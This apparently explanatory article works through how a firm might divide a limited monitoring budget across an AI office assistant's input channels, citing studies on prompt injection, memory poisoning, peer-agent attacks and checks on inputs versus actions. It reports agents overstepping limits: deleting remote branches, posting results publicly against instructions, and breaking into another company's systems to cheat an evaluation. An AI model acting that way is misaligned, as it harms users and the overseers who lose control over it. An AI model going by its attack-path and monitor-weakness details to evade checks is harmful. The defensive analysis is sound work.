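# Dividing a limited monitoring budget across an AI agent's input channels

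## What the monitoring budget is and why it has to be divided

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far, writes either text or a call to a tool, and reads the result before taking its next step. A monitor is a person or separate system that reads part of this traffic and flags what looks harmful. Few organisations have the resources for their best monitor to read everything. Their monitoring budget is the money, computing and human attention available for monitoring in a given period, plus the delay they can tolerate. Choosing which traffic the best monitor should read is difficult because text reaches an agent by several routes, called input channels, and any of them can carry something that leads the agent to do harm.

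### One task, four channels

In an invented example, an employee at a mid-sized firm asks an AI office assistant to pay a printing company's October invoice and tell the team when the payment has gone through. That request is user input. The assistant searches the mailbox, and the mail tool returns the printing company's email, which is a tool output. In its memory, where it keeps notes from earlier tasks, the assistant finds that invoices under $2,000 need no second signature. Then the purchasing department's agent sends a peer message (text from one AI agent to another) saying that the printing company has changed banks and giving a new account number. The assistant calls the payment tool, which sends the money.

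Any of the four could have caused that money to go to a thief. The employee might be the thief. A stranger might have hidden a line in the email telling the assistant to pay a different account. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. The note about signatures might be false because of memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful content in what an agent stores and later rereads. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a simple way to do this, in which an attacker gets the agent to summarise a text containing instructions into its memory, and the instructions continue to affect later tasks unless someone cleans the memory. The same survey describes attackers who forge messages between agents or register fake agents.

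A line in an email can have this power because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs as one continuous sequence, with only markers to show which is which (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Nothing in the architecture separates them, so the model processes a planted instruction through the same mechanism as a genuine one. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the attacks in 85 papers by the component they enter through. It rates prompt injection by the user, memory poisoning, tool manipulation and tampering with messages between agents all as "high" in severity, so its ratings don't help in choosing between them.

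### Where the harm comes from

Not all harm arrives in a message, and this limits what reading messages can achieve.

A check on incoming text can catch a malicious user who asks plainly for something harmful. A more careful user splits the goal into requests that each look innocent, which Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call a decomposition attack in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Even a very good monitor may miss this attack if it reads each message separately. It would have to read the requests together.

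When content is planted, an outsider wrote the harmful text and the user is innocent. Checks on incoming text suit this case best. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards on the company's coding agent, describes a detector that scans web pages, files and other tool outputs before the agent reads them. When something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector adds a warning to the text.

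An agent can also make mistakes or overreach without any attacker. One user asked Anthropic's agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body of code), and it began deleting the copies on a remote server. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only inside the company. The public benchmark it was working on asked contributors to post theirs publicly, and the model did so. A check on incoming text could have covered both sets of instructions without detecting anything hostile.

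Last, an agent might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account that it did not see this in practice at the time. But the line between this and overreach is blurry. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems on their own initiative, looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

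A check on incoming text can catch planted content and some malicious users. It does little against an agent that errs or schemes, because that harm first shows in what the agent writes and does. Messages between agents are a partial exception, since one agent's output is another's input, and a check on that channel may catch the first agent's error. Anthropic runs one check when its agent hands work to a helper agent and another when the results come back. It runs the second because something the helper read may have hijacked it. Still, a firm that spends its whole budget on incoming text has almost no protection from its own agent's mistakes.

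### Cheap monitors and strong monitors

A monitor usually scores each item by how suspicious it looks, and its operator sets the threshold at which the monitor flags an item. A flag may block the action, warn the agent or alert a person.

In this field a cheap monitor is one that costs little enough to run on all traffic, such as a fixed rule or a small classifier. A strong monitor is more accurate, and its cost confines it to part of the traffic. It may be a large reasoning model or a human reviewer. For monitors built on language models, Pramod and colleagues give a cost formula that comes down to this:

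cost per task = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × tokens written × number of samples)

Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and samples are repeated verdicts that some operators average. Prices differ roughly tenfold between model tiers, and the monitor's design affects the cost as much. In a task of 20 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once reads 10,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation each time a message arrives reads 105,000. Asking the monitor to reason step by step before its verdict makes it write ten to a hundred times as many tokens.

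A probe avoids most of this because it is a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that a language-model monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running the system, while a probe adds almost nothing. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), the probe is a single list of numbers (4,096 for one of the models) that the monitor multiplies against the activations. The researchers timed a version that needs more computation because it rereads the conversation separately, so they did not measure the near-zero overhead that the design permits.

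A monitoring model's price is only a rough guide to its strength. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested mainly models costing less than $10 per million output tokens, and the share of misbehaviour they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%.

### Detection, false alarms and coverage

Three rates measure a monitor's performance. Suppose the firm tests the office assistant's strong monitor on 100 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, and the monitor flags 90 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless. Its detection rate, the share of harmful items it flags, is 90%, and its miss rate is the remaining 10%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 1%.

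Coverage is the share of a channel's messages that the strong monitor reads. The assistant receives 6,000 tool outputs a day. If the strong monitor reads 300 of them, coverage is 5%. The monitor's test score of 90% applies only to the messages it reads, so if the firm picks the 300 at random, it can expect to catch 90% of 5%, or 4.5%, of the harmful outputs.

### What the budget is made of

Money is the easiest part of the budget to count. Suppose a strong check costs the firm ten cents and the assistant takes in 10,000 messages a day across all its channels. Checking every message would cost $1,000 a day. If the firm will pay $50 a day, it can check 500 of them. Real bills can be much larger. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on model fees to investigate the July break-in. The evidence included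 about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

Computing capacity is a separate limit from money, because more of it can't always be bought right away. METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its processing limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Monitoring also uses machines that are needed for other work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved a lot of its computing to new monitoring systems, in remarks reprinted by the newsletter thezvi.

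Delay matters most when an action cannot be undone. A check on a payment has to finish before the payment goes through, so the employee has to wait. If a strong check takes five seconds and runs on each of 20 messages in turn, the task takes 100 seconds longer. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without calling the more expensive check, partly to avoid delaying routine work. The user can review and reverse these edits later.

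Human attention is probably the scarcest of the four, and it wears out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% refused it, compared with 89% for the automated check. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so people do seem able to pay attention when the question looks worth it.

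For the office assistant, 500 strong checks a day at a false-positive rate of 1% produce about five false alarms. Strong checks on all 10,000 daily messages would produce about 100, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours a day.

The shortage is worse for some companies than for others. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher, the company had one of its most powerful models read 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. Most firms that rent an agent can't do that, because they don't make the model or control the computing. Even at OpenAI, people get involved last. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before the human response.

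### The audit budget

Treating expensive review as a fixed quantity owes much to AI control, a line of research that plans for an agent that may itself be the adversary. According to Pramod and colleagues, the original setup, which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published in 2024, allowed only 2% of trajectories (full records of individual runs) to go to costly human review. This share is called the audit budget. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the budget limits false alarms, since a monitor that flags 5% of harmless runs would exceed a 2% budget on false alarms alone. The percentage is a choice about how much review someone will pay for, and Pramod and colleagues allow 10% in their own tests.

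In AI control, harm can enter only through the agent's actions. The office assistant's adversaries are more likely to be outsiders than the assistant itself. Their messages are available to read, but monitoring them helps only if someone reads the right ones.

### The question

The assistant's 10,000 daily messages divide unevenly:

| Channel | Messages a day |
|---|---|
| User input | 1,000 |
| Tool outputs | 6,000 |
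| Memory | 2,000 |
| Peer messages | 1,000 |

Spreading 500 strong checks evenly covers 5% of each channel, while using them all on user input covers half of that channel and none of the other three. Neither plan accounts for how dangerous each channel is. Most of the tool outputs may be routine calendar entries, but one false note in memory can mislead the assistant every time it reads that note.

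Attackers may also switch channels in response to monitoring. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats AI oversight as a game in which a defender with limited resources commits to an inspection pattern and an attacker observes it before choosing where to strike. If the firm guards user input heavily and an attacker finds out, the attacker may try email next.

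The firm must divide its 500 checks among four channels that differ in volume and danger, and the division may change which channels attackers use. It cannot look up the best division. *AgentSoV* (2026), a study of monitor placement in multi-agent systems, notes that no dedicated benchmark yet tests placement under a budget in such systems.

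## Listing the channels and estimating the risk in each

An unlisted channel gets no monitoring, so the list comes before the estimates. The office assistant's four channels (user input, tool outputs, memory and peer messages) are a fair start, but each covers several routes with different authors. One way to find these routes is to go through the full record of an ordinary task and ask how each input reached the model and who could have written it.

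### Channels that are easy to forget

Tool descriptions are probably the easiest channel to miss, because they look like part of the software. Before a task begins, the program gives the model a short description of each tool it may call, including what the tool does and what information it needs. The tool's publisher writes this description, so if the firm got its calendar tool from an outside supplier, the assistant reads that supplier's text at the start of every task.

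If an assistant is in a team's group chat, messages that look like user input can come from anyone there, including a contractor who joined last week and has no authority to give the assistant instructions.

An agent also receives answers to its own questions. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to Maria, and the assistant asks which Maria. The employee replies by pasting a line from a recent email. The assistant receives that line as the employee's answer, even though an outsider wrote it.

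*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways content can enter an agent's memory. An agent may save a note because some text tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep anything useful. Some programs summarize a long conversation when it reaches a size limit and store the summary. Others let the agent turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Summaries deserve particular suspicion because the instructions for writing them usually don't tell the model to separate the user's words from text from a web page.

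Finally, agents leave files for later sessions and load "skills", packages of instructions and code for a particular job. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) reports attacks that begin in a skill package and reach a later session through a file. Some succeeded through every part of the package the researchers tried. The later agent may see only the file, with no trace of the code that produced it.

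For the office assistant, the longer list looks like this:

| Route | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Requests from the employee | The employee |
| Group chat | Anyone in the group |
| Answers to the assistant's questions | The employee, and the author of anything the employee pastes |
| Tool outputs | Anyone who can email the firm, share a file or publish a web page |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or updates the tool |
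| Memory | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read |
| Saved files and skills | The assistant in earlier sessions, and whoever publishes the skill |
| Peer messages | Other agents, drawing on anything they have read |

While the firm's systems are secure, no outsider can write directly to memory or send peer messages. An outsider can still influence both indirectly, by writing something that the assistant or another agent reads.

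### What to record about each channel

For each channel the firm needs four things: its volume, who can write to it, how readily the agent obeys it, and the damage if an attack gets through. The last three feed a simple estimate:

harm per day = attacks per day × share of attacks the agent obeys × damage when it obeys

Volume isn't in the formula because it affects only the cost of monitoring the channel. Until a firm has monitored live traffic long enough to count attacks itself, the best guide to their number is who can write to the channel. Damage depends on what the agent can do next. A successful attack may reveal a meeting if the assistant can only read the calendar, but the same attack can move money if the assistant can call the payment tool.

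Researchers have mostly measured how readily agents obey an attacker's instructions, usually with the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate describes the researchers' own attacks, run on models and software that may differ from the firm's, and it doesn't measure how often real attackers try. It is still the best available evidence of how readily agents obey, and it varies a great deal between channels.

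### The same text in two places

Most tests can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the attack, because researchers write different attacks for different channels. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, kept the attack fixed. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office, travel and banking tasks while an attacker tries to divert it with planted text. The attacker controlled one tool and planted the text either in the tool's output or in its description. The text was byte-for-byte the same in both conditions, as were the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success. The researchers tested thirteen models from six providers on four sets of tasks, for 6,830 attempts in all.

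On average the two places look about equally dangerous. Attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool outputs and 31.5% through descriptions. But individual models behaved very differently:

| Model | Success through tool outputs | Success through tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

The 13 models make 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the model that was safer against bad tool outputs was less safe against bad tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would reverse order. So a firm that compares two models with a tool-output test learns very little about which is safer against a bad tool description.

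For most models, testing tool outputs alone understates the worse rate by only a small absolute amount. Sakib and colleagues calculated a mean gap of 9.1 percentage points but a median of only 1.4, and the mean falls to 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. A firm with a typical model would miss little of the risk by testing only tool outputs. However, those two models were also the only ones that scored below 10% on tool outputs, so a cautious buyer would have picked them.

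To test whether a model does worse on the same channel across different kinds of work, the researchers found each model's worse channel on three sets of tasks and used it to predict the worse channel on the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of cases, though with only 13 models that figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 92%). They found no comparable pattern when they made predictions for a provider whose models they had left out. A firm can therefore take some guidance from earlier tests of its own model on other work, but not from another provider's results.

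The experiment covers two channels and one main family of attack text. The attacker's request also mattered more than the text's location, once the researchers accounted for differences between models. Any single rate is therefore a rough estimate.

Defences turned out to depend on the channel too. The researchers tried three of them on three models, using banking tasks only:

| Defence | Success through tool outputs | Success through tool descriptions | User tasks completed without an attack |
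|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark off outside text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filter the available tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut attacks through tool outputs by almost half but didn't reduce attacks through descriptions. The paper describes marking off outside text as a substantial help on tool outputs too, but in these results it made a difference of 0.7 points. The filter stopped every attack by withholding tool specifications from the agent, which also eliminated more than half of the useful work.

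Tool descriptions are few and seldom change, so a strong monitor can usually read every one when the firm installs or updates a tool. They should still be listed as a channel, but they need hardly any of the daily budget.

### Text that arrives with the user's authority

The agent's software attaches a role, such as user or tool, to each piece of text, and that role can matter more than the content. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran a personal agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models.

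| Where the attack arrived | Attacks per model | Success rate across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% for every model |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% to 20% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% to 100% |

The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Opus, none of the attacks in a local document succeeded, but one in email and all 15 in group chats did.

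The researchers traced the messages through OpenClaw's code and found a likely cause. The program passed group messages to the model under the user role, while tool outputs had a separate role. A stranger in the chat therefore had the same standing as the agent's owner, even if the stranger's account had never paired with the agent and couldn't message it outside the group.

The 100% rate thus largely reflects how one program labels group messages, and a firm whose software labels them differently might see a much lower rate. The channels are also harder to compare than in the AgentDojo experiment, because the chat attacks were direct requests, while those in email, documents and web notes used ten kinds of disguise. Four cases are too few to give a rate for repository links. Still, it makes sense to check how the software labels each channel before paying for any tests. If a label is wrong,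 correcting it may be worth more than adding a monitor.

Answers to the agent's own questions raise a similar problem. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) took tasks from AgentDojo and removed one detail that the agent could not look up, such as a date or a recipient, so that it had to ask. They placed an attack inside the answer. For comparison, they ran the same attack through a tool output on the complete task. The benchmark has 728 scenarios, and they tested ten models.

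For OpenAI's o3, the success rate was 1.8% through tool outputs and 34.0% through answers. The rates were 1.1% and 24.3% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 11.1% and 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.7 had rates near zero in both settings.

Those settings differ both in whether the agent is resolving an uncertainty and in which channel delivers the text. To separate the two, Sehwag and colleagues also delivered the attack through an ordinary tool output while the agent was waiting for clarification. The effect was small and mixed. Attack success rose by 2.3 to 5.0 points for the Gemini models, barely changed for GPT-5.4, and fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models. Most of the increase between the two settings therefore seems to come from the channel. An agent that has asked for information treats the reply as useful, and an instruction inside the reply can pass for part of the task. Agents under attack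 often finished both the user's task and the attacker's, which would make the attack hard for a user to notice.

Attacks in the user's own messages had the highest success rate, more than 60% on several leading models, while attacks in tool outputs almost never succeeded on those models. This rate overstates the risk, because an agent is supposed to do what its user asks, and a request to send a file or make a payment isn't suspicious in itself. The risk becomes serious when somebody else can write with the user's authority, as in a badly labelled group chat or a pasted answer.

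A filter on incoming text helped less with answers than with plain user messages. On Gemini-3-Flash, it cut attack success from 85.5% to 37.3% through user messages, but only from 35.7% to 27.0% through answers. An answer mixes the detail the agent needs with text it should ignore, so a filter can't discard the whole answer. The benchmark probably understates the problem in one respect, because every scenario has one missing detail and one question, while real conversations move between topics.

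### What happens to a poisoned memory

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent stores a false note, retrieves it during a later task, and then acts on it. Studies from 2026 measured these steps separately, and their results differ widely.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) covers the setting closest to the office assistant. Its agents handled email and calendar invitations and kept notes on what came in. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, because most of the designs save nearly everything. The attack changed what the agents did in a later task about 60% of the time. Agents acted on planted notes least often, 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model, with the design that treats memories as examples of past work rather than as established facts.

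Torres and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection on the same agents, and it failed almost every time against three of the five designs. A firm that tested only whether an email could hijack its assistant immediately might have concluded that the mailbox was safe, when the main danger came from the note the assistant made of the email. The risk estimates for tool outputs and memory therefore need separate tests, even when the same email feeds both.

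Their rates may be higher than those in a large deployment. The memories held one simulated working week, so when the agent searched for something relevant, it had few entries to retrieve other than the planted note. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six larger models, with separate figures for each hurdle. These are their results for notes meant to change what an agent does:

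| Step | Later request on the same subject | Later request on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieves the stored note | 94% to 98% | 13% to 18% |
| Agent acts on it once retrieved | 60% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| Whole attack succeeds, including storage | 3% to 66% | 0% to 5% |

A false note about invoices is likely to do harm when the next invoice arrives and unlikely to do any before then. To estimate the damage, the firm needs to know how many tasks will involve invoices before someone deletes the note. Waiting doesn't reliably reduce the risk. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that in several settings, attacks still succeeded at high rates after five harmless interactions.

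The 3% to 66% range is wide mainly because the models differed in how often they stored these notes. When they managed their own memory, GPT-5.4 stored 97% of the notes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. Sonnet resisted mainly at that step, since it acted on 60% of the relevant notes that reached it. Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on Sonnet's public web version, which stored 24 of them. An attacker can also pick out attacks that work and reuse them, so a low average across many attacks is only modestly reassuring.

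Storing a note and acting on it are different events, and a test can easily confuse them. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) ran 29 hosted model versions through a sequence in which an agent stores a false rule and later writes an email. Seven sent a sensitive document to the attacker's address in at least nine runs out of ten, and eleven more did so in some runs. Three others never leaked the document in 40 runs each, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the task asked only for a draft and these models almost never sent any email. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 runs of 20, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5. The tools were simulated and most versions had only ten runs, so the exact rates mean little. To measure this risk, a test needs a later task that gives the agent a chance to do the harmful thing.

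The software around the model also affects the risk. Dash and colleagues ran the same model in two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted content and acted on 17% of what it had stored. Hermes stored 67% and acted on 65% of that. About one attack in twenty was therefore both stored and acted on in OpenClaw, compared with more than two in five in Hermes. Hermes saves notes more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw checks memory only when the agent decides to search. Both habits make Hermes more useful on long projects. However, Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and they gave the agents much of the planted text directly, labeled as outside data, instead of through a real mailbox or browser.

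Memory is also harder to monitor than a channel where attacks are easy to recognize. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit instructions but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. A detection rate measured on tool outputs may therefore be far too high for memory.

### Peer messages

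There is less evidence on peer messages. The most alarming figure comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models would run harmful software. It found 94.4% of the models vulnerable to a direct request, 83.3% to a planted document, and 100% to a request from another agent. The three models that resisted the document, one of which also resisted the direct request, complied when another agent asked.

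These figures are shares of models. Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable on a channel if any one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Over 18 independent attempts, a model that obeyed a tenth of the time would be counted as vulnerable about 85% of the time. The receiving agent's only job was also to carry out what the other agent sent. The result is therefore good evidence that models trust peer agents too much, but it can't be used in the formula as an attack success rate.

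Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured several channels in one system, which is closer to what a planner needs. Six agents analysed financial documents together, and the researchers made 50 versions of each of 14 attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 19% of the time through user input, 43% through tool outputs and 31% through messages between agents. The tool outputs category included tool descriptions, through which attacks succeeded 42% of the time. The models date from 2024, and for each attack the researchers reported the highest rate among three of them, so the order of the channels is more informative than the rates themselves, which are probably too high for a current system.

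The ranking of channels also varies between studies. User input ranked last in this system but first by a wide margin in the clarification study, probably because the attacks had different goals. Paul and Nandy counted an attack as successful when an agent stepped outside its permitted role, which the agents had instructions to refuse. In the clarification study, the attacker's goal could pass for an ordinary errand. Because the success rate for user input depends on what is requested, a firm should test that channel with the requests it fears.

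Some figures for peers are lower. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time. In a second system, where a lead agent coordinated helpers, two kinds of attempt failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated one of them up to 15 times, it succeeded in three of five trials. These samples are too small to settle much, but they rule out treating 100% as the normal rate.

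It is easier to control how many people can write to the peer channel than how much the agents trust its messages. In Paul and Nandy's system, signing each message digitally and recording where its content came from reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 2.8%. These measures should stop forged messages, but a signature alone probably wouldn't stop a genuine agent that has read something malicious, since that agent signs its messages like any other. If an office assistant's peers read outside email, the risk in their messages comes partly from their own tool outputs.

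### The office assistant's numbers

All the numbers in the running example are invented. They are larger from here on because the firm has now given the assistant to its whole staff. To keep the sums short, the longer list is grouped into four rows again. Answers to the assistant's questions count as user input, and saved files count as memory. The firm keeps the assistant out of group chats. A strong monitor reads tool descriptions and skills whenever they change, which takes too few reads to matter.

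| Channel (invented figures) | Messages a day | Attacks a day | Damage per missed attack | Harm a day with no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Tool outputs | 100,000 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Memory writes | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Peer messages | 20,000 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 150,000 | 28 | | 105 |

The memory row now counts notes when the assistant writes them, whereas the earlier example counted them when it read them. Damage is the average harm from a missed attack, including attacks the assistant ignores, in arbitrary units where user input is 1. For example, the assistant obeys 40% of missed attacks in tool outputs and each of those does 10 units of harm, so the average is 4. Memory has the highest figure because the assistant rereads its notes.

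A cheap monitor reads every message and catches 50% of the attacks in each channel, which leaves 52.5 units of harm a day. The strong monitor caught 90% of attacks in its original test, but it catches only 80% of those the cheap monitor missed, because they are harder to spot. After using the strong monitor to check the messages that the cheap one flagged, the firm can afford to run it on another 30,000 messages a day, about a fifth of the traffic.

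Using the same detection rates in every channel is a simplification, and the results on memory suggest it is an optimistic one. The damage column is the least reliable part of the table. If the firm switched to a model that obeyed 10% of the attacks in tool outputs instead of 40%, damage per missed attack would fall from 4 to 1, and the channel's daily harm would fall from 80 units to 20. Models in the AgentDojo experiment differed by more than that, so the firm would have to re-estimate this column whenever it changed models.

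## Choosing where in the agent's work to check

Suppose a thief's email gives the office assistant a false account number for the printing company. The firm can catch the fraud at two points. An input check screens the email before the assistant reads it. An action check reviews the payment when the assistant calls the payment tool.

An action check on the payment tool covers every channel, because every payment goes through the same call whether a false number came from an employee, an email, a note in memory or another agent. It also covers the assistant's own mistakes, which input checks mostly miss. There may also be much less to read, since only some of the 150,000 messages the assistant receives each day can lead to a payment.

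But the check comes late, when the assistant may already have spent an hour on the thief's task or saved the false number in its notes. If the check misses the bad payment, the money is gone. It may also lack context, since a $1,840 payment looks the same whether or not the account is the right one. An input check runs early and can read the suspicious text itself, but nobody knows yet whether the assistant would obey that text.

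### Judging content and judging actions

The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues released in October 2026 allows a direct comparison. It has about 6,200 traces, each recording a conversation between a user, an agent and its tools. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful request into parts, and others contain prompt injections in tool outputs. The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on these traces and on harmless ones.

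They also marked a harm window in each harmful trace, which runs from the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful to the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one trace, a user leads the agent through a phishing scheme one request at a time. At message 14 the agent drafts an email that claims to come from an IT department, which could still be innocent. At message 25 it sets about sending the email to employees, and the window opens. The agent then logs in with the passwords it collects, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker, which closes the window. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the window.

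The benchmark measures detection regardless of timing with AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

These results use Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the monitor. The timing columns allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

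| What the monitor judges | AUC, split-up requests | AUC, injections | First flag in window, split-up requests | First flag in window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in the whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 0.985 | 43% | 95% |
| The agent's current action, given that message alone | 0.904 | 0.921 | 33% | 62% |
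| Passages that a first model picks out for a second to score | 0.953 | 0.990 | 50% | 90% |

Judging the action is much better than judging content at detecting injections, and only slightly worse at detecting split-up requests. The advantage on injections also holds for weaker monitors. In a family of Qwen models, the AUC for judging actions on injections fell from 0.98 with the largest model to 0.81 with the smallest, while the AUC for judging content never exceeded 0.71.

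The monitor's low score of 0.521 means that it can't tell whether the agent obeyed an injection, but an input check might still detect the injection itself well. The harmless traces in the injection half of the benchmark also contain injections, but in those the agent refuses the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. The monitor looks for harmful content, so it finds the same kind of planted text in both groups, which is probably why no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%. A firm that wants planted instructions out of its mailbox, whether or not the assistant obeys them, would count many of those false alarms as successes.

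Action checks do worse on timing. On split-up requests, the monitors that judge actions flag 78% to 94% of harmful traces at some point, but their first flag falls in the window for only 33% to 50%. Nearly all the other first flags come too early, often at preparatory steps that do no direct harm. Accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the timing score by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five configurations where Pramod and colleagues tried it. Early flags are a bigger problem when they block the agent, because they stop someone who may have done nothing wrong. If they only alert a human reviewer, they give the reviewer more time.

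The monitors also flagged agents that were refusing to do harm. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful traces in which the agent declines at the point where the harm would have begun. With most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, far above the 10% limit.

All of these traces are synthetic. One Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and made up the tool outputs, and language models marked where the harm in the split-up requests began. In 40 traces labelled twice by different models, the labels agreed on the exact message 67.5% of the time. The injections all follow one template, and the main tests include no adaptive attacker, meaning one who learns how the monitor works and adjusts the attack. The researchers also chose each timing threshold on the same traces they used for scoring. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered Gemma's timing score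 on split-up requests by about 12 points on average. Scores on a firm's own traffic are likely to be lower, but judging actions has a large enough advantage on injections that some of it would probably remain.

### What an action check may not know

A tool call's effects are often hard to predict from the call alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that runs a standard command to clear out old build files. What the command deletes depends on a file in the project, so a monitor that reads only the command can't tell whether it will remove just the build files or also the source code and its history.

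To measure the problem, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. They then varied what the approver, a language model that allows or blocks each command, had to go on:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
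|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the effects the system observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Giving the approver more of the conversation made it stricter, but only the observed effects made it better at telling the twins apart. To observe these effects, the researchers' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container with no network connection and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect. The approver gets a short report of these effects. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something safer. On a separate benchmark of coding tasks, Caper raised the cost of approval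 from $0.017 to $0.019 per task and added about half a second to each allowed command.

The check has to come before the effects become permanent. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that runs each command, shows the agent what changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

Caper handles only shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), and harmful code could run harmlessly in the container and do damage later. Neither of the researchers' benchmarks includes an attacker who tries this. Payments can't be tested in a container either, because resetting the container doesn't return the money. For the office assistant, the nearest equivalent is a lookup in the firm's own records. Giving the payment check the account number the firm used last month supplies the missing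 context and uses almost none of the monitoring budget.

### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

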